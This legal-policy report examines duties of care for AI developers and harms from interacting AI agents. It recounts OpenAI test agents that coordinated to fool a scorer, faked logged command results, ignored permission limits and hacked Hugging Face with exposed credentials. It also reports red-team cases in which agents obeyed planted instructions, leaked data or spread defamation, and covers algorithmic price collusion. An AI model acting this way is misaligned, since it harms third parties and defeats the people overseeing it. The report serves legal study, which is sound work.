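# A Legal Duty of Care for AI Developers and the Harms of Interacting AI Agents

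## What is a duty of care, and why do interacting AI agents put it to the test?

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. Drivers owe one to pedestrians, and doctors owe one to their patients. Judges in the United States and Britain developed most of this law case by case, and legislatures have since added further duties by statute. Courts and lawmakers are now working out what the duty should require of companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), because their systems increasingly take actions as well as answer questions. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments, with little human direction. When a single agent does damage, a court can ask the people behind it familiar questions. But agents also interact with each other, and those interactions can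 cause harm even when no agent's actions look wrong by themselves.

### The five elements of negligence

The duty of care is part of tort law, which gives people a remedy for harm that others wrongfully cause them. In America, tort law is mostly state law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains, and it aims to compensate injured people, deter dangerous behaviour and sometimes punish. Many lawyers regard negligence, the wrong of causing harm by breaching a duty of care, as the core of tort law. Open Casebook's *Negligence*, a teaching text, divides it into five elements: duty, breach, factual cause, legal cause (which American lawyers usually call "proximate cause") and damage.

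Suppose a motorist looks at a phone instead of the road and knocks down a pedestrian. The motorist owed a duty, because everyone who drives owes reasonable care to other people on the road. Looking at the phone breached that duty, because a reasonable driver watches where the car is going. Courts have several tests of reasonableness for harder cases. Factual cause depends on what would have happened if the motorist had been watching the road. If the pedestrian ran out so late that an attentive driver would have hit them too, the phone did not cause the injury and the claim fails. Legal cause limits liability, typically to injuries that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated. The motorist therefore pays for the pedestrian's broken leg, but probably not for the job interview that a bus passenger missed in the resulting traffic jam. Damage means an injury that the law recognises, which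 excludes a near miss, however bad the driving. The pedestrian has to prove all five elements to win.

The requirement to show damage is a bigger obstacle in claims about software than in claims about cars. Courts readily hear claims for bodily injury and property damage, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses, such as lost revenue. An AI agent with access to a bank account can cause large losses of this kind. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) imagines a developer whose carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a consumer. He argues that no one, including the developer, would be liable to that consumer under existing American negligence doctrine.

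A defendant that took reasonable care pays nothing under negligence, but under strict liability it still pays for the harm it caused. American courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and to varying degrees to sellers of defective products.

### Private claims and statutory duties

In the motorist's case, the victim enforces the duty by suing for money after the event. A company owes this private duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, as *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out. The duty does not depend on a contract.

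A legislature can adopt the same idea and have a regulator enforce it. The Online Safety Act Network's *Response to the Australian Government's Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act*, written by British advocates of this approach, offers the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 as a model. That law followed a disaster at the Welsh mining village of Aberfan, which killed nearly 150 people. The safety legislation of the time protected only mine workers, none of whom were hurt, so it did not cover the disaster. The network argues that a general duty covers people whom the drafters of specific rules forgot, which is attractive when nobody can list in advance what a technology will do.

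Britain's regulation of social media is a recent example. Part 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, whose heading includes the words "duties of care", requires online platforms to assess the risk of illegal content on their services and keep the assessment up to date. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company that fails in its duties up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to the government's explainer, *Online Safety Act* (2025).

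Ofcom can act on a poor risk assessment before anyone has come to harm, which a private plaintiff cannot do, but a fine does not compensate a victim. The statutory standard also differs. As the Online Safety Act Network describes it, a regulator judges the care that went into a company's processes, so a platform can get some individual decisions wrong and still comply. When a victim sues a company that has also broken a safety statute, van der Merwe and colleagues write, courts often treat the violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, while compliance with the rules does not normally protect a company by itself.

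### Developers, deployers, users and third parties

An AI agent is not a legal person, so a victim has to sue a person or a company. The developer is the company that trains an AI model or builds an agent on one. The deployer is the business or person that puts the agent to work for its own purposes. The user is whoever gives the agent instructions, and may be the deployer, an employee or a customer. A third party is someone the agent harms who is neither its user nor its developer's customer.

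A hypothetical case from van der Merwe and colleagues illustrates these roles. A user tells a newly released model to make money, and the model does so by hacking into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. The account holders are third parties who neither chose the product nor accepted any terms of service, so a duty owed to the public at large matters most to them. Van der Merwe and colleagues think the developer may well be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against such a malfunction, which they consider at least arguably foreseeable. Because the case involves only one model and one user, there are few possible defendants and the misconduct is easy to identify.

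### How agents fail together

When groups of agents cause harm, the misconduct can be much harder to find. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey by more than forty researchers for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts these harms into three failure modes: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It distinguishes them by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. The survey excludes risks that would arise in essentially the same way from a single system, so its classification is a good guide to the risks that interaction adds.

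Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal and still fail to reach it. Hammond and colleagues took two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, and trained one further on American driving rules and the other on Indian ones. Both then had to make way for an ambulance coming up from behind. The American rules required moving to the right and the Indian rules to the left, and the pair blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The experiment was crude, as its designers concede, because the models picked simple moves from written descriptions of a road. The result is still awkward for negligence law, because the failure came from pairing two models that each followed the rules of the road a careful developer would have taught it.

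In this scheme, conflict covers any case in which agents with partly different aims reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. A low-stakes example is an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Hammond and colleagues cite measurements from GovSim, a test in which Piatti and colleagues (2024) had agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on industrial pollution. Of the fifteen language models tested, even the most advanced kept the shared resource from collapse in only 54% of cases. In a war game by Rivera and colleagues (2024), agents ran eight simulated countries, and all five language models studied showed some form of escalation, even from neutral starting conditions. The models in both experiments are now well behind the frontier, so the figures are a poor guide to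 how often current agents would fail, but the incentive to take more than one's share remains.

Collusion is unwanted cooperation, and the evidence for it here comes from a real market. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that adjusted prices in response to competitors, the weather and past prices. Assad and colleagues (2020) found that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with any competition. Hammond and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted their pricing to collude. They add that a pricing system can learn that collusion is profitable without its developer intending it, and that existing law may not forbid every form of such behaviour. Negligence law would not obviously help the motorists who overpaid either, because their loss was purely economic.

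The three failures will probably develop differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. Conflict and collusion could get worse as agents become more capable, because in those cases the agents are succeeding at goals that are at odds with the result people want.

The survey identifies seven risk factors behind the failure modes, and these factors overlap and can combine. Information asymmetries arise when one agent knows something that another does not, and may have reason to hide it. Network effects let a small change or error in one agent spread through the whole group, and selection pressures reward undesirable behaviour in training or in the market. Destabilising dynamics can arise when agents adapt to one another. In 2011, for example, two simple pricing bots on Amazon kept responding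 to each other until both priced a biology textbook at $24 million. Commitment and trust problems stop agents from making promises that others can rely on, so they all miss gains they could have shared. Emergent agency means that a group has abilities or goals that no member has. For instance, someone could split a cyberattack into steps and give each step to a different model that had passed its safety tests. The seventh factor is security, because an attacker can use any connection between agents as a way in.

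Emergent agency and destabilising dynamics seem the hardest of the seven risk factors for a plaintiff to base a claim on. A developer could examine its own agent thoroughly and find nothing wrong, because the problem appears only when agents interact. According to the survey, developers were still testing their systems in isolation in early 2025.

### Two problems of liability

The survey is mainly technical and gives liability a single paragraph, but that paragraph identifies two difficulties that recur throughout the subject. It is often unclear who, if anyone, is responsible for what one agent does, and because liability usually depends on a failure to take reasonable care, the developer and the user may both escape it if neither intended the harm or should have expected it. Hammond and colleagues found little case law on what developers and users should expect of AI agents. There is more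 litigation now, and Ramakrishnan describes a first major batch of tort suits over general-purpose AI models, including one over a chatbot that allegedly encouraged an underage user's suicide. But such a suit concerns one system talking to one person, so it does not settle what a developer should expect when its agent interacts with someone else's.

The other difficulty is how to divide responsibility for one harm among several agents, even when it is clear which person or company answers for each. Hammond and colleagues suggest that the existing doctrine of joint and several liability could help, since it lets the victim collect the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers, who then divide it among themselves. But they say it would help only once the problem of who answers for a single agent is solved. If nobody was at fault, there is no wrongdoer to collect from. The survey also warns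 of "accountability diffusion", by analogy with bystanders who each leave it to the others to help, and notes that some group behaviour may be impossible to attribute to any single agent.

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that, despite difficulties like these, agents require targeted refinements of tort law and no fundamental overhaul. Courts already handle accidents with several contributors, such as motorway pile-ups. How far that experience applies to AI agents depends heavily on who built and ran them, so three settings need separate treatment.

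### Three settings

In a one-company group, the same developer builds and runs many agents. Often an orchestrating agent divides a task among the others. The group may also form without anyone's permission, as in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents in a security test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. There is only one company to sue, so the difficulty is in proving breach and foreseeability. A plaintiff has to show what the developer should have anticipated about the group's behaviour, which may differ from that of any agent in it.

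In a cross-company chain, agents from different developers pass parts of one task to each other. Suppose that a retailer's purchasing agent sends an order to a supplier's agent, which sends payment details to a third company's agent, and the money goes to the wrong account. The error could have started at any handoff, the point where one agent passes a task, instructions or data to another, and somebody could also have caught it there. This makes it hard to prove causation and divide the loss, because each company can blame the agent before or after its own. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that a chain of responsibility among many agents may have no unique end. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes detailed promises about how each agent will behave, so that an investigator can trace the fault to whichever agent broke its promise.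 It compares the task to assigning responsibility within a corporation or an aircraft's flight system.

In an open population, many agents with different owners share no common task but affect each other because they operate in the same place, such as a market or a social platform. The German petrol stations and the Amazon booksellers are examples. There may be no breach of duty in such cases, since harm can result from how the agents react to each other even if every owner took reasonable care over its own agent. There are also often many victims, and where each has lost only a little, few will find it worth going to court.

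## What harm have interacting agents caused so far?

In the best-documented case, a group of agents run by one company, OpenAI, attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing them. Open populations of agents have a longer record of losses, because trading and pricing programs were reacting to each other years before language models could act on their own. Most of that software was far simpler than today's agents. There is little evidence on chains of agents from different companies, and the closest available evidence comes from a laboratory.

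### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The test gives an agent a program with a known weakness, and the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove that it broke in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access. It left off many of the safeguards in its public products so that the test would show the models' full abilities. OpenAI attributes most of what followed to a research model that it never planned to release (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

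In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the agents' behaviour from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Two of the three work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They trace the episode to tasks, perhaps 30–40% of the test, that no agent could complete in the intended way. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these tasks used a shared internal service to ask other agents for help. More than fifty agents joined the resulting message board within hours, and about 1,200 eventually used it.

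The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag, so they began working together to fool it. Some tried to falsify the records of their actions. Others looked for earlier test runs that might show how the scorer worked, and Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find them. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shared them with the group. By the afternoon of 11 July about 700 agents were attacking Hugging Face's systems.

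Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to understand the scorer, and less to steal answers. Many agents had already recognised that their tasks had no legitimate solution. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but they joined because they expected it to help the group and tended to help their "peers". The break-in improved no agent's score, because OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its flag.

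The evidence suggests interaction made the harm worse. Agents divided up the work and built on each other's discoveries. Some deliberately risked failing their own task so the others could learn from the result, which a lone agent would have had no reason to do. They also adopted each other's goals. OpenAI describes an agent that held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because it lacked permission, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. A few refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

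How much the group added is still uncertain. A single agent found both the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's systems. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the main model, so they could not test what it would have done alone.

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. Agents in training began leaving each other messages in May, and by the end of that month an internal team had noticed both message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a security alert led staff to an earlier message board, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. Heavy agent activity knocked out the shared service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board, and resumed its security tests on 7 July, before the leaders of its response understood what the messages meant. The company already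 monitored the written reasoning of many of its models for misconduct, but not in these tests. It believes its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI at first called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). California, which sued the company in November, alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

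### What the attack cost

The documented damage is serious, but its financial cost is hard to estimate. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the machines or processes that handle users' datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They took credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging system, and copied some private data into public repositories. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used someone's account at another, unnamed company to store files. Separately, on 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

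According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI, the company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users rely on. Such tampering would have made the number of potential victims much larger.

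None of these accounts gives a figure for Hugging Face's loss. The clearest estimate is of OpenAI's own costs. Forlini (2026) valued the computing time that OpenAI had spent on its investigation by early August at between $4 million and $15 million in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, although OpenAI may have diverted that time from research instead of buying more. If Hugging Face sued for negligence, a court might treat much of its loss, such as staff time and rebuilding work, as purely economic, which would make the claim harder to win.

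The evidence about the agents' behaviour has limits too. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The company restricted them to seven questions, set the dates they could examine and had the right to redact unpublished information. They report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. There was so much material that they had to delegate most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the attack. These agents made errors and sometimes interpreted the behaviour they reviewed too favourably.

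The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had faked the recorded result of a command. All the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. A plaintiff who had to prove what a group of agents did would depend on the same kind of records, and would first have to get them from the developer.

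The attack is also a poor guide to how often agents would do something similar in ordinary use. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT could cut their tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI made this measurement itself, but a reduction is plausible because the July tests left out protections that customers normally get.

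### Agents with different owners

No incident or study from 2026 documents a loss in a cross-company chain in nearly this much detail, but that does not show such losses are rare. If a retailer's agent and a supplier's agent together misdirect a payment, each company sees only its own half of the exchange and may well record an ordinary mistake.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which outsiders could contact other people's agents. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging services. Each agent had its own virtual computer and email account, and a human owner with authority over it. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The paper presents eleven case studies of failure, most of which needed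 only one agent and one manipulative person. In one, an agent refused to reveal a social security number but then forwarded the whole email that contained it.

A few failures did involve a second agent. In one test, a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages and always add a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. They also designed a protocol for coordinating with each other without being asked. The tokens cost little, but the owner was paying for a conversation that an outsider had started and that had no built-in end.

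Another case is closer to what could go wrong when one agent hands work to another. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and to keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added invented holidays on which Ash was supposed to behave in particular ways. Ash complied, emailing Flux to try to make it shut down and removing people from the server because of a list of banned members that the researcher had planted. It also passed the link to another agent without being told to. Ash's own actions caused the damage in this case, but the link shows how one agent could pass corrupted instructions to another while appearing to share something useful.

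In a third case, after the two weeks had ended, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner and told the agent to spread an invented warning about a dangerous man. Within minutes, people on Ash's mailing list were asking about the message. The researcher had also wanted other agents to repeat the accusation on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, but Ash could not post there because of an unrelated suspension. The case therefore shows one agent defaming someone to people, but not the planned spread from agent to agent.

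Contact between agents sometimes helped. Two other agents, Doug and Mira, received the same request to move a file, and Mira complied while Doug refused. When they compared notes, Doug warned that the researcher was probing their systems, and Mira adopted the stricter policy. But in a separate test, the same pair received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. They correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the supposedly hijacked account whether it was genuine, then congratulated each other on their caution. When a developer offers a second agent as a safeguard, it is not an independent check if it shares the first agent's blind spot.

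Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, which takes only one example, and did not try to estimate how often they do. People initiated most of the agents' actions, and software faults often stopped scheduled tasks from running. The experiment is also weaker evidence about cross-company chains than it first appears, because it did not test what happens when two businesses, each with its own customers and its own idea of the task, connect agents that they built separately. The four agents on one chat server all ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the two on the other server both ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Doug and Mira also had the same owner.

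### Markets and other open populations

The classic example of harm in an open population is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by staff of the two main American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructs what happened. That afternoon, when investors were already nervous, an investment company used an automated program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling rate according to trading volume, without regard to price or time. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and then began selling them rapidly to each other. This increased trading volume, so the first program sold faster.

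In 14 seconds, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts. Share indices that were already down by about 4% fell a further 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier. Trades at less extreme prices stood, so some people who sold at the wrong moment lost money.

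Human misconduct may also have contributed. American authorities later prosecuted a British trader, Navinder Sarao, for placing large orders he never intended to fill, including on the day of the crash. But the feedback between the selling program and the high-frequency traders did not require anyone to break a rule. These programs followed fairly simple instructions, so the crash is better evidence of how interaction can amplify a loss than of what modern agents are likely to do.

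For pricing software, the strongest evidence from a real market is still the German petrol study. Laboratory work helps to explain how the stations' margins could have risen without any agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had programs learn to set prices by trial and error in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, yet they typically earned 70–90% of the extra profit that full collusion would have brought. When the experimenters forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut prices too, and both then gradually returned to the higher level, the same pattern of punishment and forgiveness that holds human cartels together.

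Those programs took so long to train that some economists doubted the result would matter in practice. Language models largely remove that obstacle. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put pairs of GPT-4 agents in charge of competing firms and asked them to pursue long-run profit. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, although their instructions did not mention collusion, and seemingly harmless changes in wording affected how high the prices went. A business could therefore raise its customers' prices through an instruction that a careful lawyer would have approved.

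Trading agents can behave similarly. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated markets in which programs learned to trade for profit. The programs earned more than competition should allow, without communicating or intending to collude. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and all of these markets were much simpler than real ones. Better models might compete harder or collude more skilfully, and simulations with older models cannot show which they would do.

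Social platforms add a different kind of harm, false accusation, though so far on a small scale. Moltbook registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues. After Ash, a test agent, posted there about deleting an email that contained a made-up password, an agent from outside the experiment put Ash on a public list of "arrests" for credential theft. The same mistake about a person or a business could be defamatory, and other agents might act on it before anyone noticed.

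Real losses have come from one company's group of agents, in the Hugging Face case, and from open populations of agents, in the petrol and share markets. The evidence that language-model agents can collude on prices is still experimental. Researchers deliberately provoked the documented failures between agents with different owners that deal with each other directly, and those failures caused almost no losses.

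## Do AI developers already owe a duty of care, and what would pending bills add?

American developers already owe a duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. They generally owe no such duty to a stranger who loses only money, and financial loss is the harm AI agents can most easily cause. Legislators have tried several ways to fill this gap. Of the main statutes and bills, only California's AB 316 is in force, and it removes a defence without creating a duty.

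### What judges already require

The general duty of care applies to everyone, whatever technology they use, so it already covers AI developers without a new law. In a 2024 paper, van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a company whose researchers ask a new model to write a computer worm to test what it can do. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment measures and damages property on a large scale. Van der Merwe and colleagues think the company could be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions, even though it had not released the model. Two years after the paper was published, OpenAI's agents got out of a test and into Hugging Face.

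Whether a victim can recover depends heavily on the kind of loss. Courts call a loss "purely economic" when it does not follow from injury to the victim's own body or property. Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule against recovering such losses with two cases. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamboat's propeller, and the Supreme Court refused to compensate the company that had hired the boat and could not use it. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants prepared an inaccurate audit report, and a lender that relied on it lost money. New York's highest court rejected the negligence claim because the lender had no special relationship with the accountants.

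A courier whose van is wrecked can recover the earnings lost while it is off the road, because that loss results from damage to the van. A shop that loses a day's sales because someone's AI agents knocked out its cloud provider is in much the same position as the company that hired the steamboat. A business whose money goes to the wrong account after a miscommunication between two agents is also in that position, since nothing physical was damaged.

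*AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, mentions a small real case in which OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly spent someone's money without authorisation. A user in that position has a contract with the developer, however unfavourable its terms, but a third party has no contract at all.

The duty to avoid causing emotional harm is narrow too. It covers, for example, people put at risk by a physically dangerous activity and some people who see a close relative killed. Ramakrishnan cites a 2011 New Jersey case in which vegetarians sued a restaurant that had served them meat. The court held that the restaurant owed them no duty of care to protect them from the resulting distress.

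Developers may also escape liability when someone else's wrongdoing comes between their carelessness and the harm. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts increasingly let another person's misuse block a claim only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI companies have publicly acknowledged that people may misuse their models, so they would have difficulty arguing that misuse was unforeseeable. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from claims over foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be socially undesirable or difficult to administer. Courts in different states could therefore reach different results about AI.

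Interacting agents complicate this limit further. One company's agent might obey a harmful instruction from another company's agent without any person intending harm. A court would then have to decide whether the instruction resembles an outsider's crime, which might excuse the developer of the agent that obeyed, or an ordinary hazard that the developer should have prepared for.

### Agents that act like wrongdoers

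The rule on economic loss would protect the careless developer in Ramakrishnan's example of a sales agent that defrauds a consumer. He compares that developer to a famous stock trader who also trains parrots. One parrot escapes and makes seemingly intelligent market predictions, and someone buys shares on its advice and loses money. The trader owes this investor nothing, even if letting the parrot escape made the loss entirely foreseeable. Most people would see a large moral difference between the trader and the developer, but existing negligence doctrine treats them alike.

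Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a new duty for developers to take reasonable care not to create and release agents whose behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort if a comparable human did it. Intentional torts are wrongs, such as fraud and false imprisonment, for which a person is normally liable only if they acted deliberately.

He rejects broader duties. A general duty to prevent financial loss would cover far too much, and even a duty not to enable fraud could expose a programming teacher to claims over a student's later crimes. A general duty to prevent severe emotional distress might make a developer liable for withdrawing a model its users had become attached to.

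In one of his examples, which resembles the Hugging Face attack, a malfunctioning model repeatedly enters someone's online database. It destroys nothing, but the owner has to spend heavily to understand the threat and guard against it. A person who did this might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, yet the owner has no remedy in tort law. Ramakrishnan relies here on *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), in which California's highest court rejected a claim over unwanted emails that had neither damaged nor impaired Intel's computers. Hugging Face would have a stronger case because the agents ran code on its machines and took its credentials, but its costs also came largely from understanding the threat and guarding against it.

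Ramakrishnan argues that judges could take this step without waiting for legislation. Courts created the privacy torts when older torts no longer matched common ideas of right and wrong. Developers also have an unusually close connection to an agent's misconduct, because they made the agent and its disposition to misbehave. Many developers also promised governments to guard against such behaviour, which may have reduced the pressure for regulation.

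The promises seem the weakest of these grounds. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that AI executives signed a White House commitment in September 2026 to develop their technology safely, and that President Trump called it "morally binding". A developer could argue that Trump would not have described it that way if he expected a court to enforce it.

His best precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). New York's highest court allowed a negligent supervision claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded outsiders, even though the loss was financial. The majority emphasised that the bank knew or should have known, from the employee's past behaviour, that he was especially likely to commit fraud. The dissent objected that this was a textbook economic loss, for which established doctrine allowed no recovery.

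A judge who agreed with the dissent would leave any change to the legislature. Even the majority's reasoning does not fit AI perfectly, because it depended on one man's record, while a developer may know only that models like its own sometimes deceive people in tests. Ramakrishnan thinks this knowledge makes fraud foreseeable, and the argument is strong against a developer whose own tests revealed the deception.

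Another long-standing fear is "indeterminate" liability, in which one careless act costs an unknown number of strangers an unknown amount. Ramakrishnan would start with cases in which the victim reasonably relied on an agent's false statement, and he treats unreasonable reliance as a harder question. That limits who can sue but not how many victims there may be. A flaw in a popular model is present in every copy, so agents built on it could defraud far more people in a day than one employee could.

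### Garcia and Raine

The best-known lawsuits over general-purpose AI concern deaths allegedly linked to chatbots, so they test a duty of care where it is already strongest. Reason (2025) suggested that two of them, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, could soon clarify whether AI companies owe such a duty.

*Garcia* partly answers whether AI developers already owe a duty of care. A fourteen-year-old boy in Florida killed himself in 2024 after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the developer and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of her claims, including negligence, and accepted that releasing the app could create a foreseeable risk of harm and therefore a duty. The judge also let product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design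 rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The companies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech, but the judge declined to accept this at that early stage.

At that point in a case, a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. The ruling therefore does not establish that the company was careless or caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide those questions. Other courts may find the reasoning persuasive, but a trial judge's ruling does not bind them.

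In *Raine*, the parents of a sixteen-year-old Californian sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide, which followed months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility that November and argued that he had misused the product. In his 2026 article's list of early litigation, Ramakrishnan cites a court order for *Garcia* but only the parents' complaint for *Raine*.

A ruling for the parents would matter a great deal to families in their position. It would help a company whose money an agent had misdirected much less, because the parents' case concerns a death, a kind of harm that negligence law has always covered.

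### State laws

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI did so autonomously. The plaintiff must still prove every element of negligence, and the statute expressly allows other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies.

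AB 316 probably changes less than its wording suggests. "The agent did it by itself" was never a promising defence, since an agent cannot be sued in its developer's place. Developers can still use the better defence that the agent's behaviour was not foreseeable, meaning that no reasonable developer would have expected it.

Colorado went further in 2024 and enacted a duty of reasonable care. SB 205 would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, which help make important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans, to use reasonable care to protect consumers from discrimination by those systems. Only the state's attorney general could have enforced the duty, and a company that met the law's detailed requirements would have been presumed to have used reasonable care. The legislature postponed the start date from February to June 2026, then reportedly removed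 the duty in May 2026 through SB 189, before it had applied. The duty would have been of little use against accidents between agents anyway, because it covered only discrimination.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, came close to imposing a duty about safety itself. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. An earlier draft required "reasonable assurance" of safety, but legislators replaced this with "reasonable care", a more familiar standard from negligence law. The attorney general would have enforced the duty, and victims would have gained no new right to sue.

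California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. He objected that the bill selected models by cost and size without considering whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. His objection is especially relevant to interacting agents. For example, the pricing programs that raised German petrol margins would have fallen far below the bill's threshold. California and New York have since passed laws that require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but these laws impose a duty of disclosure rather than a duty of care.

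### The AI LEAD Act

The most detailed proposal in Congress on private claims is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would let victims bring product liability claims in federal court, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

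The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* defines harm to include financial injury, reputational injury and serious emotional distress. This would remove much of the common law's restriction on the kinds of loss a victim can claim for. The bill would require developers to take reasonable care in designing their systems and providing instructions and warnings. "Design" covers the choice of training data, testing and "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not treat a surprising ability as separate from its product.

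A plaintiff who challenged the design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. That could be difficult without access to the developer's research. The bill would help somewhat by letting a court infer a defect from an incident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, as long as other causes were not solely responsible. It would also prevent developers from using contracts or terms of service to waive a victim's rights.

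The bill also goes beyond a duty of care. A developer would be liable, even after taking "all possible care", if a defect made a system unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it. Deployers would be liable as developers mainly if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, or if the actual developer was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction.

The bill could be of limited use in a case like Hugging Face's, because a court might conclude that a company could not bring its own claim. The section that creates the right to sue lists only individuals, groups of individuals, and federal and state attorneys general, although the bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer" and its definition of a claimant includes companies.

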